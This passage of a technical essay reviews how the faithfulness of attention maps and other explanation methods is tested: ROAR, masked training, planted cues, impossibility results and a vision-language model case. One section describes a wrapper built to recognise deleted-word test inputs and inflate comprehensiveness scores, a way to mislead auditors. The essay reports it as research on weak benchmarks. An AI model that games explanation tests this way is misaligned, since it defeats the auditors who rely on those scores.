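The main objection to ROAR is that the retrained model isn't the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose each picture has two pixels, each coloured black or white by a separate coin toss, and the correct label is the colour of the first pixel. A badly trained model uses only the second pixel, and a faithful map of that model highlights it. After ROAR removes the second pixel, the new model learns to use the first and labels every picture correctly, so the faithful map fails the test. A map that highlights the first pixel regardless of the model passes, because the new model can only guess without that pixel.

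This example adapts a proof by Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, that a map can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point less formally: ROAR mostly indicates how well a method finds the dataset's key features, while an ordinary removal test measures one particular model. Madsen and colleagues accept that Recursive ROAR evaluates an architecture rather than a single trained model. That may be enough for a developer choosing an explanation method for a type of classifier, but an auditor usually needs to know about the model in use.

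Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection and argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, especially compared with random removal, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is plausible when the original model is accurate, since it must have used some informative inputs. It's less convincing for any particular input, because two accurate models can use different evidence when a picture contains more than they need.

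Song and colleagues weaken the reply further with an experiment on real photographs. They blurred the importance maps from several methods before running ROAR. The blurring used neither the model nor the photograph, so it couldn't add information about what the model used. Yet the blurred maps scored better than the originals in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR, and in 78 of 81 under ROAD, a later variant designed to reduce leakage.

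The likely reason is that blurring makes the removed area more compact. On a dataset of bird photographs, after half the pixels were removed at random, the retrained model's accuracy was 71.0% when the removed pixels were scattered and 28.2% when they formed one rectangle. Compact masks therefore keep their advantage after retraining, so a vision transformer's patch-by-patch map could score better in ROAR than a map of scattered pixels without being faithful.

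### Training the model under study on random masks

Hase and colleagues want to test the model itself, but on inputs that it has learned to handle. They object that importance scores based on unfamiliar inputs reflect the random starting weights, the order of the training examples, and design choices such as the strength of regularisation. They call such scores "socially misaligned" because people expect an importance score to show what the model learned from its data.

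Their remedy is to show the model each training text twice, once whole and once with a random 50% to 95% of the tokens removed, with the same label both times. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text datasets. When the tester removed random words, the accuracy of these models fell by up to 22.9 points less than that of ordinary models. The choice between mask tokens, deletion and attention blocking made little difference.

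The training also changed the explanation scores, usually for the worse. The table gives the comprehensiveness of LIME explanations for BERT.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| BoolQ | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| FEVER | 0.34 | 0.22 |

Sufficiency on SNLI also got worse, from 0.20 to 0.27. Hase and colleagues conclude that high scores are easier to get from an ordinary model, because a strange input more easily pushes its confidence to zero or one. Another possible cause is that a model trained on texts with missing words may have learned to use whatever evidence remains, so each deletion really does matter less to it. But comprehensiveness for integrated gradients on SNLI improved, from 0.34 to 0.43. The study didn't test attention maps, so it can't show how much of their usual score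 comes from unfamiliar inputs.

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens, anywhere from 0% to 100%, in each text of the other half. RoBERTa models trained this way on 16 datasets lost no accuracy overall, but they needed up to about twice as many passes through the data. The tester then follows the steps of Recursive ROAR without retraining, recomputing the map from the same model after each round of masking.

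A model trained on randomly masked text may still handle explanation-based masks poorly, since these may remove every emotional word in a review. The 2024 study therefore uses a statistical check to compare the model's internal vectors for the masked test texts with those for randomly masked validation texts. Only the models trained with masks passed consistently, except on a few datasets at 100% masking. Passing doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar, because the check can only find evidence that they are unfamiliar.

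Scores were higher in this test than in Recursive ROAR. For gradients in RoBERTa, the score was 40.4% on SST, up from 26.1%, and 96.3% on the two-fact questions, up from 57.8%. The increase may come partly from removing label leakage between training and test, and partly from training with masks, which produces a different model. Explanations that work by masking tokens did best, as one would expect with a model trained to handle masks. The nine methods tested didn't include attention.

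This design largely answers the objection to ROAR if the developer deploys the model trained with masks, because the tested model is then the deployed one. If a model is already in use, masked training still means testing a different model, though the change is less drastic than training from scratch. The method also doesn't transfer directly to language models that generate text from left to right, because their pretraining includes no mask token.

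### Staying close to an existing model

Several methods try to adapt an existing model to masked inputs while changing it as little as possible. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model once, on inputs with random parts missing, and use it to test every explanation, whereas ROAR needs new models for each explanation method. When testing, they remove only a random portion of the top-ranked parts of the input, and never more than they removed during fine-tuning.

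To check whether a test ranks maps correctly, Zheng and colleagues took maps from known methods and replaced more and more of each map with noise. If noise only makes a map worse, the correct ranking runs from the least noisy version to the most noisy. On small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset, ROAR ranked the noisy versions of Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the reverse order. Its rank correlation with the correct order was −0.99 when the top-ranked pixels were removed, compared with 0.60 for F-Fidelity. On a second photograph dataset, the correlations were −0.63 for ROAR and 1.00 for F-Fidelity. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's failures partly to leakage, since the positions of the removed pixels can give a retrained model information about what was there.

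Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another reason why ROAR can misjudge good maps. Many methods give negative scores to inputs that count against an answer. ROAR removes the highest scores first, so parts of an object with negative scores stay in the picture and the new model learns to recognise the object from them. Attention maps avoid this problem because they have no negative scores, but any evidence that gets little attention can remain in the same way.

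Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked inputs, removing the rest, and fine-tuning only the model's last layer, so the earlier layers, which extract the features, stay unchanged from the explained model. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The test is also less demanding, because a map no longer has to highlight all the evidence in a picture, only enough for the model to use.

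Cai and colleagues support their test by noting that it ranked integrated gradients above simpler gradient methods on three small image datasets, as theory predicts. On ImageNet, however, integrated gradients did little better than random for Swin, a transformer. They blame the explanation method and suggest two mathematical causes. They may be right, but if results that contradict the theory count only against the explanation method, results that match the theory can't support the test. Their experiments cover gradient-based methods but not attention maps.

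Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, did test attention. They fine-tuned a copy of a vision transformer to imitate the original. The copy receives a picture with random patches blocked, and training pushes its prediction towards the original model's prediction for the whole picture. If $f$ is the original, $g$ the copy and $x_s$ the visible patches, the ideal copy satisfies

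$$g(x_s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, f(x) \mid x_s \,\big]$$

The copy outputs the average of the original model's predictions over all pictures that contain the visible patches. This defines "removing a patch" precisely and bases the test on the original model's predictions instead of the correct labels. The copy may still compute those predictions differently internally, so the test is much more relevant to the claims about the region and the ranking than to the claim about the mechanism.

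Covert and colleagues used photographs of ten kinds of object (ImageNette) and X-rays of bones and joints (MURA). In the table, lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. ViT Shapley, their own method, is a separate network trained to estimate each patch's average effect when added to different sets of other patches.

| Ranking | Photographs, deletion | Photographs, insertion | X-rays, deletion | X-rays, insertion |
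|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.847 | 0.849 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.793 | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.890 |
| Attention rollout | 0.880 | 0.938 | 0.692 | 0.845 |
| ViT Shapley | 0.691 | 0.985 | 0.307 | 0.971 |

Both attention maps clearly beat random order on deletion, even though the copy had learned to handle missing patches. This supports the claim about the region better than the same result with black squares would. Rollout did not beat random order on insertion in either dataset, perhaps because a few patches scattered over a large object reveal as much of it as a cluster does. ViT Shapley did much better than attention on deletion, so attention missed many of the patches that mattered most. The comparison somewhat favours ViT Shapley, as the ERASER comparison did LIME, because ViT Shapley learned from the copy's responses to blocked patches.

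Covert and colleagues also ran the test with full retraining, and several other methods then did better than ViT Shapley when the top-ranked patches were removed. They suspected that the retrained model was inferring the object's location and shape from the pattern of missing patches. When they retrained without the position labels that give a transformer each patch's location, accuracy again fell fastest with ViT Shapley's rankings over the first few deletions.

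## Tests on models whose reasoning is known, and inflated scores

When an attention map does badly in a removal test, either the map or the test may be at fault. With an ordinary model it's hard to tell which, because nobody knows the correct explanation. If testers know the model's full rule, they also know the correct explanation and can check the score against it.

### Redundant, joint and opposing evidence

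Three small hypothetical programs read a film review and output the probability that it is negative. All output 0.5 if they find no evidence. The first outputs 0.9 if the review contains "dreadful", "awful" or both. The second outputs 0.9 only if the review contains both "fell" and "flat". The third adds 0.4 for "dreadful" and subtracts 0.2 for "charming", so a review with both words gets 0.7. Each program reads a review that contains both of its words.

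| Rule | Map highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Wrong conclusion a tester might draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dreadful" or "awful" | "dreadful" | 0 | 0 | From comprehensiveness: "dreadful" had no influence |
| "dreadful" or "awful" | both | 0.4 | 0 | None |
| "fell" and "flat" | "fell" | 0.4 | 0.4 | From comprehensiveness: "fell" is the whole explanation. From sufficiency: "fell" is irrelevant |
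| "fell" and "flat" | both | 0.4 | 0 | None |
| "dreadful" against "charming" | "dreadful" | 0.4 | −0.2 | From either score: "charming" played no part |
| "dreadful" against "charming" | "charming" | −0.2 | 0.4 | From either score: the program didn't use "charming" |
| "dreadful" against "charming" | both | 0.2 | 0 | From comprehensiveness: this map is worse than one without "charming" |

A word that the programs ignore, such as "film", scores 0 on comprehensiveness in all three and 0.4 on sufficiency in the first two. Comprehensiveness therefore doesn't distinguish "dreadful" from "film" when "awful" is also present, and sufficiency doesn't distinguish "fell" from "film".

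Joint evidence also causes double counting. "Fell" and "flat" each score 0.4 on comprehensiveness, for a total of 0.8, which is twice the confidence that could be lost. With opposing evidence, a map that correctly marks both words gets half the score of a map that leaves one out. Liu and colleagues' violation test would count "charming" as a failure for an attention map, although the program used the word.

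With two clues, a tester can avoid these mistakes by running the model with both clues, without the first, without the second, and with neither. In that order, the outputs are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 for the redundant pair, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 for the joint pair, and 0.7, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.5 for the opposing pair. But ten clues would need 1,024 runs, so most tests remove inputs in a single order. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that whichever of two redundant clues is removed first then looks useless. Recursive ROAR gets to the second clue by retraining the model and recomputing the map.

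Removal tests could not settle a claim about a model's mechanism even if they covered every possible input. Suppose two programs each label a review negative if it contains any negative word. One reads from left to right and stops at the first negative word, while the other always reads the whole review. If "dreadful" comes before "awful", the first program never reads "awful", so a faithful map of it highlights only "dreadful". A faithful map of the second program highlights both words. The two programs give the same output for every text, so no removal test can tell them apart.

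The same limit applies to most published scores. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight of them, including comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the area under the insertion curve, in a common form. The only information about the model that any of the eight uses is its outputs on the original input and on altered versions of that input.

### Planted cues

Researchers can't read a simple rule off a trained network, but they can build a dataset that leaves it only one useful rule to learn. Redundancy can spoil this kind of test too. In an earlier dataset of dogs and birds, the background always matched the animal, and the dataset's creators treated the background as the correct explanation because a model could classify the pictures from it alone. Zhou and colleagues found that a model trained on this dataset could also classify the pictures from the animal alone. In their own tests, they therefore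 assign new labels at random and add a cue that matches them, so nothing else in the data predicts the labels.

They tested attention this way on 12,000 beer reviews. They changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in reviews labelled negative. A recurrent network with one attention step reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3%.

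In a second experiment, Zhou and colleagues made the articles match the label in only one half of each review. In the other half, they changed all the articles to one randomly chosen word. When the useful articles came first, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, about four times their share of the words. But the standard deviation across runs was 25.7 points, and in one run nearly all the attention fell on them. When the useful articles came second, they received 12.0% and the useless ones about 12.6%.

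For these models, the results are strong evidence against the claims about the region and the ranking. The claim about the mechanism is harder to judge, because a recurrent network can copy an article's identity to neighbouring positions before the attention step, as it did in Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated models. Attention may have collected the information from those positions, in which case the map would be correct about the positions used but wrong about which words the information came from.

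Comprehensiveness might not have exposed the problem clearly, because each review contains many articles and any one of them is probably enough. At ERASER's 1% and 5% cuts, masking with even a perfect map would usually leave some articles in place, so that map could score almost as low as the attention map.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added examples to ordinary datasets, making each dataset 20% larger. The added examples contained invented tokens that determined the label. The cue was either a single token, a token that counted only if a second token was present, or a pair of tokens whose order gave the label. On test texts that all contained the cue, models trained on the enlarged datasets were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were 50% accurate. This confirms that the models trained on the enlarged datasets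 had learned the cue and that nothing else in the test texts gave away the label.

The table shows the share of cue tokens in short film reviews that each method ranked at the top (first for the single token, in the first two for the pairs).

| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (vector length) | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient (vector length) | Recurrent | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
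| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient × input | Recurrent | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME | Recurrent | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

In the recurrent model, the gradient found single tokens but only about half of the tokens in a pair. On a dataset of Wikipedia comments, a reader would have to go down 26 places in its ranking, on average, to find both tokens of the context cue. Small choices also changed the results. Averaging the entries of BERT's gradient vectors instead of taking their length lowered the results from about 0.99 to between 0.41 and 0.45 on the film reviews. LIME's result fell from 0.88 to 0.62 when it hid words with BERT's mask token instead of the token for unknown words, perhaps because the model's training for the task had included no mask tokens.

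Bastings and colleagues, who didn't test attention, show that success in one known-answer test doesn't guarantee success in another, even on the same reviews. For example, a map that highlights a single planted word may miss half of a phrase.

### Known answers in pictures and language models

For images, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects. The program that writes the questions also records which object each answer depends on. The 39,761 simple questions each ask about one object, and the tested network answered 98.2% of them correctly. The paper measured how much of a heat map's total relevance fell on the right object, and how many of the highest-ranked pixels were on it.

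The network had no attention step, so the ten methods tested didn't include attention. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst, although it came first or second in all four versions of the deletion test on breast scans. The models and tasks differ too much to show which kind of test is wrong, but a good deletion score in one study doesn't mean that a method will find the right object in another. The replacement value mattered here too. Integrated gradients scored only 0.27 on both measures when its path started from a black image, and much higher when it started from the average colour.

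Madsen and colleagues object that a purely synthetic test assumes the model solves the task as intended. A network might give the right colour for a cube in a way its designers didn't foresee, and a faithful map would then fail the test. Planted cues reduce this risk, because researchers can check that the model uses the cue.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, used a test whose correct answer is known without specially training a model. For example, a language model has learned that the football club Newport County has its headquarters in Newport, but the prompt contains a passage that places it in Ankara. An answer of "Ankara" shows that the model used the passage, and "Newport" shows that it used its memory. Sun and colleagues then measured how well the five highest scores within the passage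 predict which source the model used.

Across five models and four datasets, attention from one chosen head in the last layer removed only about 9% of the uncertainty about the source. Replacing each token in turn and measuring the effect removed about 20%, though results varied widely. Sun and colleagues also tried attention from the head, in any layer, that most favoured the model's answer over the alternative, and this removed about 16.5%. This method has some advantage in the comparison, because its choice of head depends on the model's answer, which reveals the source.

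Attention may have done badly because a model can attend to "Ankara" whether it goes on to copy the word or reject it. The map would then correctly show where the model attended, but not whether the passage affected the answer. The methods also had a position bias. When the prompt contained two long passages, both attention methods tended to favour the first, while the gradient and replacement methods tended to favour the second, even when the answer came from the other passage.

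Results from planted cues only partly carry over to ordinary data. Madsen and colleagues consider tests with planted cues more valid than earlier tests of attention, but point out that a model may behave very differently on a text with a planted cue than on one without. An invented token that always gives away the label is also much stronger evidence than most words in a real review. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, because a map that misses the only useful words in an easy case deserves little trust in a harder one. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, as a trial run, developers train a model that has to use a known feature and check that their chosen explanation method finds it.

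Researchers can also use models whose reasoning is known to test the scores themselves. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) trained decision trees on artificial images and computed four faithfulness scores for their exact explanations. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, so the correct explanation is known, and a good score should rate it as nearly perfect. The study concluded that such scores "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Joint evidence may be part of the reason, since each answer depends on every question along its branch.

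### A wrapper that inflates the score

A score that works on ordinary models can still fail when someone builds a model to do well on it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, put a trained BERT classifier inside a wrapper program. The wrapper contains a detector that they trained to recognise three kinds of text: whole texts, texts without the 10% of words that an explanation ranks highest, and those top words alone. For the last two kinds, the detector also has to predict the label that the classifier gave to the whole text.

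If the detector recognises a whole text, the wrapper passes on the classifier's answer unchanged. If it recognises a text with its top words missing, the wrapper gives the original answer a probability of 0. If it recognises the top words alone, the wrapper gives that answer a probability of 1. An ordinary user sees the same predictions and explanations as before, but comprehensiveness rises almost to its maximum, which is the classifier's original confidence in its answer.

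| Explanation | Movies, ordinary | Movies, with wrapper | BoolQ, ordinary | BoolQ, with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

F1 stayed at 92.4% on Movies and 58.4% on BoolQ. On two other datasets it fell by up to 1.5 points in some versions, presumably because the detector misclassified some whole texts as altered. On Movies, a random explanation scored 0.65 with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.38 without it. Sufficiency changed much less on Movies, because the classifier's average confidence was already 85.8% when it was given only the top words.

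One reply is that nobody builds such a wrapper by accident, so the experiment shows only that people can inflate scores on purpose. The random explanations give a rough check on whether ordinary scores are inflated too. If an ordinary classifier lost confidence simply because words were missing, random deletions would also score well. They scored 0.01 on Movies and BoolQ, and between 0.04 and 0.10 on the other three datasets. The reply therefore mostly holds for these classifiers when a tenth of the words are deleted.

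However, a random run can't rule out that a classifier reacts to the particular gaps that a good map leaves. The detectors were right in 78% to almost 100% of cases, so a BERT model can easily learn to recognise the traces that deletions leave. An ordinary classifier may react to some of these traces without being trained to. When BERT had learned to handle masked texts, LIME's comprehensiveness fell on all five datasets that Hase and colleagues reported, which also suggests such a reaction.

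Comparing with random deletions would have removed most of the inflation in this experiment. On Movies, attention's lead over random was 0.17 without the wrapper and 0.24 with it. On BoolQ, attention went from leading by 0.04 to trailing by 0.06. But the comparison works only because Hsia and colleagues trained a separate detector for random deletions. A developer who wanted to mislead an auditor could train the detector on attention-based deletions alone. Random deletions might then have little effect, making attention appear far better than chance.

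Scores can also become inflated without intent to deceive. If a team trains 20 models and keeps the one with the highest comprehensiveness, it may be choosing the model that reacts most strongly to missing words. Goodhart's law, mentioned in the paper's title, is that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. A comprehensiveness score is therefore better evidence when nobody used it to choose or train the model.

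Hsia and colleagues also inflated scores on EVAL-X, a method designed to avoid some of these problems. EVAL-X gives the highlighted words to a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, and checks whether that model can recover the correct label. For each film review, Hsia and colleagues took the label that the classifier had already predicted and highlighted the words most typical of that label. They used no other information about the classifier, so the highlighted words revealed nothing about how it had made its decision. The separate model was still right 83.7% of the time with ten such words and 92.4% with 100, about the same as the classifier's own 92.5%.

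### What importance scores can't reveal

Some limits don't depend on how a test removes words. In a single attention step, for instance, each word contributes its weight $\alpha_j$ multiplied by its value $v_j$. To give the words any contributions $c_j$ without changing the map, set

$$v_j = \frac{c_j}{\alpha_j}$$

The contributions can be negative, so the same map can show "dreadful" as the brightest word whether it supports the answer, counts against it or has no effect.

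*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a related result for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Any such method can give a feature the same score in two models even though raising that feature raises one model's output and lowers the other's. Someone who sees only the score can then do no better than guess which model they have.

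The theorem doesn't cover raw attention, whose weights add up to one rather than to a change in output. It also applies only to conclusions drawn from the scores alone. A tester who reruns the model with the feature changed can tell the two models apart, which is a good reason to run removal tests despite their faults.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A stable ranking survives retraining, and a complete one puts every pair of features in order, without ties. If two features carry the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and another run a model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to reverse between the two models, so it isn't stable.

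The theorem is about a feature's overall importance to a model, not a map of one text, but the reasoning also helps with attention. A map that changes after retraining isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the model may have changed what it relies on. That doesn't account for the maps in Zhou and colleagues' tests, because every model there had to rely on the useful articles, and on average most of the attention fell on other words. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging importance over at least 25 models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. Like Recursive ROAR, this describes a type of model rather than the one an auditor has to explain.

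### When scores disagree

Shanklin and colleagues use a simple model with four inputs to prove that faithfulness scores can disagree. Because the model is so simple, neither noise nor strange inputs can cause the disagreement. The model outputs 20 when all four inputs are present, and removing one input at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The researchers compare three explanations on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error from using the importance scores to predict changes in the output, here after removing one input at a time.

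| Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different explanation comes first on each score. The explanation in the top row gives the exact effect of every single removal, yet it comes last on the other two scores. Redundancy causes much of this disagreement. Inputs 3 and 4 look unimportant when removed separately, with drops of 2 and 1 in the output, but removing both lowers it by 19.

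Shanklin and colleagues argue that such scores disagree mainly because they test different claims, not because some measure badly. Infidelity tests whether the numbers predict changes in the output, while the other two scores test only the highlighted set. More data won't make the scores agree. The argument explains less about cases where one score gives different results with different replacement values, and they leave open whether those results reflect different claims or measurement errors.

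Removal scores can also conflict with known answers. Sun and colleagues were surprised that attention revealed so little about which source a model had used, because it scored high on comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests. Elsewhere they see signs that methods with better faithfulness scores also identify the source better, so their results don't show that the two kinds of test are unrelated. But a high removal score didn't guarantee that a map could help a user identify the source.

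Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a score according to what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse someone credit. The official interpretation of the rules requires the notice to include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal. Suppose that heavy debt and a short credit history would each have been enough for a model to refuse an applicant. A notice that lists only the debt gets a perfect sufficiency score, because the debt alone leads to the same refusal. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because the model would still refuse the applicant if the debt were removed, and this low score correctly indicates that a reason is missing.

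## A worked case from a vision-language model

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* reports one of the largest masking results that any removal test of attention has produced. It tested DLR, an unusual model with two parts that attend to the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters, receives the whole picture and writes out its reasoning. A separate module with about 7 million parameters passes extra vectors to the language model.

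When the language model reaches a point that needs checking against the picture, it writes a premise, for example that the picture shows a stack of suitcases. The module combines 32 learned query vectors with the language model's vector for that premise. The queries then attend to the image features from the vision encoder, and the module turns the result into 32 vectors that follow the premise in the language model's sequence. The language model then writes a rationale, such as a description of the hat on the top suitcase, followed by another premise or the answer. The attention map shows where the module's queries attended.

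### From 83.8% to guessing

The masking test used V\* Bench, a set of 191 questions about small details in large photographs. Wu and Xie (2023) introduced it in *V\**. The pictures average 2,246 by 1,582 pixels. In 115 of the questions, the model has to name an attribute of an object, such as its colour or material, and chooses from four options. The other 76 ask how two objects are positioned relative to each other and have two options. Guessing would therefore get an average of

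$$\frac{115 \times 0.25 + 76 \times 0.5}{191} \approx 34.9\%$$

of the questions right, with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. The last column of the table divides each fall by 48.9 points, the distance from DLR's normal accuracy to guessing.

| Regions masked | Accuracy | Fall in points | Share of the possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | – | – |
| Random | 77.7% | 6.1 | 12% |
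| Most attended | 36.5% | 47.3 | 97% |

With the most-attended regions masked, DLR did no better than guessing. This doesn't prove that it was guessing, because saying it can't see the object would also count as a wrong answer. Wu and Xie told the chatbots they tested to pick the likeliest option if the object wasn't visible, but *Decompose, Look, and Reason* mentions no such instruction. Separate scores for attribute and position questions would help, because an overall 36.5% could mean 25% on attributes and 54% on positions, which is close to chance on both, or 40% and 31%, in which case some evidence about attributes survived the masking.

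### What the fall supports

Several results support the paper's inference. The gap of 41.2 points between the two kinds of mask is far too large to be noise, even with only 191 questions. Random masks did little harm, so the model's reaction to damaged pictures can't explain most of the fall in accuracy. Accuracy dropped to about the level of guessing, so the masks based on the map must have covered nearly all the evidence the model could use. If the map had pointed to the wrong places, masking them should have done about as little harm as random masking.

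The gap is also about the right size for a map that finds the relevant object. Wang and colleagues found a gap of 38.7 points on V\* Bench when they masked boxes around the known evidence, though they used a different model.

DLR's design also avoids some of the usual problems with attention maps. Its map comes from a small module rather than from hundreds of heads in the language model, and the learned queries contain no information about the picture until they attend to it. Everything the 32 vectors convey about the picture has to pass through the module's attention, except what the premise vector already holds.

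All this is strong evidence for the claim about the region, at least on average. It provides little evidence about the ranking, because the paper tests only one number of masked regions.

### Missing details

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* describes the masking in two sentences, and its appendix covers the training but not this test. The paper doesn't specify the number or size of the masked regions, what replaced them, or how many random draws the test used. It also doesn't specify whether the mask covered pixels or image tokens, or how the test combined the maps when DLR wrote several premises for one question.

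The unmasked accuracy of 83.8% corresponds to 160 right answers out of 191, but no whole number of right answers out of 191 gives 77.7% or 36.5%. Those two figures may be averages over several runs, or they may come from a subset of the questions. Averaging would make sense for the random masks but is harder to explain for the attention masks, because DLR always picks the most likely next word and should give nearly the same answers each time.

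The number of regions matters most, because it determines how precise the map has to be. According to *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), one image token in a Qwen model covers 32 by 32 pixels, so an average V\* Bench picture at full size has about 3,500 tokens. Suppose the target fills four of them and random masks do harm only by hiding it. If hiding any one of the four ruins the answer, scattered masks over about 3% of the picture would cause the loss in the table. If all four must be hidden, the masks would need to cover about 59%. A map that locates the object within an area of the picture that size would be nearly useless, whereas 3% would be very informative.

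### A map trained to match another map

In the last stage of its training, DLR received a reward for each answer, part of which depended on the attention map:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.1\, e^{-D(A_{\text{target}} \,\|\, A_{\text{module}})} & \text{if the answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

Here $A_{\text{module}}$ is the module's attention map, and $A_{\text{target}}$ is a map for the same premise from another, frozen model. The paper's example is SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The divergence $D$ is zero when the two maps are identical and grows quickly if the module puts little attention on a place that the target map marks. A correct answer therefore scores up to 1.1, depending on how well the maps match.

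In the paper, wrong answers get no map bonus, so that training doesn't reinforce attention that leads to errors. But the bonus doesn't require the answer to depend on the module. For example, the language model might find an umbrella in its own image tokens and name the colour correctly. DLR would still get the bonus if the module's map highlighted the umbrella.

The training therefore pushes the module towards locating objects well, and any good object locator might pass the masking test. SigLIP's own map might pass it, although SigLIP has no access to DLR's reasoning. Wu and Xie's results suggest that general-purpose tools can find many of these objects. A language model without a search tool scored 45.0% on V\* Bench. A similar model scored 62.3% when a ready-made object detector located the objects for it, and 62.8% with a different detector.

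Without the map bonus in training, DLR's accuracy on V\* Bench fell by only 1.2 points, to 82.6%. That is about two questions, a difference that could easily come from a different training run. The small drop suggests that DLR doesn't need a close match with the target map to answer these questions. But the module may have learned to find the objects anyway, from the reward for right answers or the earlier training stages. The language model may also have answered without much help from the module.

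The small loss therefore doesn't show that the map is unfaithful, or that the bonus had little effect on where the module attends. The bonus did matter in general, because accuracy without it fell by 16.2 points on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about pictures, and by 8.4 and 11.4 points on two broader benchmarks.

Repeating the masking test on the version without the bonus would be informative. If masking based on its map caused an equally large fall, the bonus couldn't be the reason DLR passed. If its map highlighted irrelevant places while accuracy stayed at 82.6%, the module's attention would appear to have little to do with the answers on V\* Bench.

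### Two routes from the picture to the answer

The language model receives the picture directly as well as through the module. If the test masked the picture itself, as the paper's wording suggests, it hid the evidence from both the module and the language model. Accuracy could then fall by the same 47.3 points even in a version of DLR whose language model ignores the 32 vectors completely. The module would still highlight the object, because training rewarded it for doing so, and the language model would still be unable to answer once a mask hid the object.

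The other results make it likely that much of the fall came from the direct route. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 79.6% without the module, so it can answer most of these questions from its own image tokens. The module and all of DLR's training together added 4.2 points, or eight correct answers, while masking removed about 90. This comparison is rough, because the training may have made the language model depend on the module for questions it could once answer alone.

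Studies of similar models give more reason for doubt. These models also insert extra vectors before the answer, but the vectors come from the language model's own internal states instead of a separate module. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) removed the vectors from four such models or replaced them with noise, zeros or vectors from an unrelated picture. On V\* Bench, each model stayed within two percentage points of its normal accuracy under at least one of these changes. In *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave one of these models, Monet, identical extra vectors throughout, and its accuracy on V\* Bench rose by 0.5 points.

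Viveiros and colleagues blame the training data, in which the extra vectors usually described a part of the picture that the language model already had. Training therefore did little to make the model use the vectors. The researchers then trained a model on pictures with that part masked, so that only the vectors contained that information. This model scored 75% with the right vectors and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones. DLR is closer to the unmasked case, because its module and language model receive the same picture.

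A sharply focused attention map isn't evidence of use either. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that models attended to a narrower part of the picture at the extra vectors than while writing the answer. Yet replacing the contents of those vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. In several of the models, the markers that open and close the block of vectors preserved 78% to 100% of the benefit without the vectors between them.

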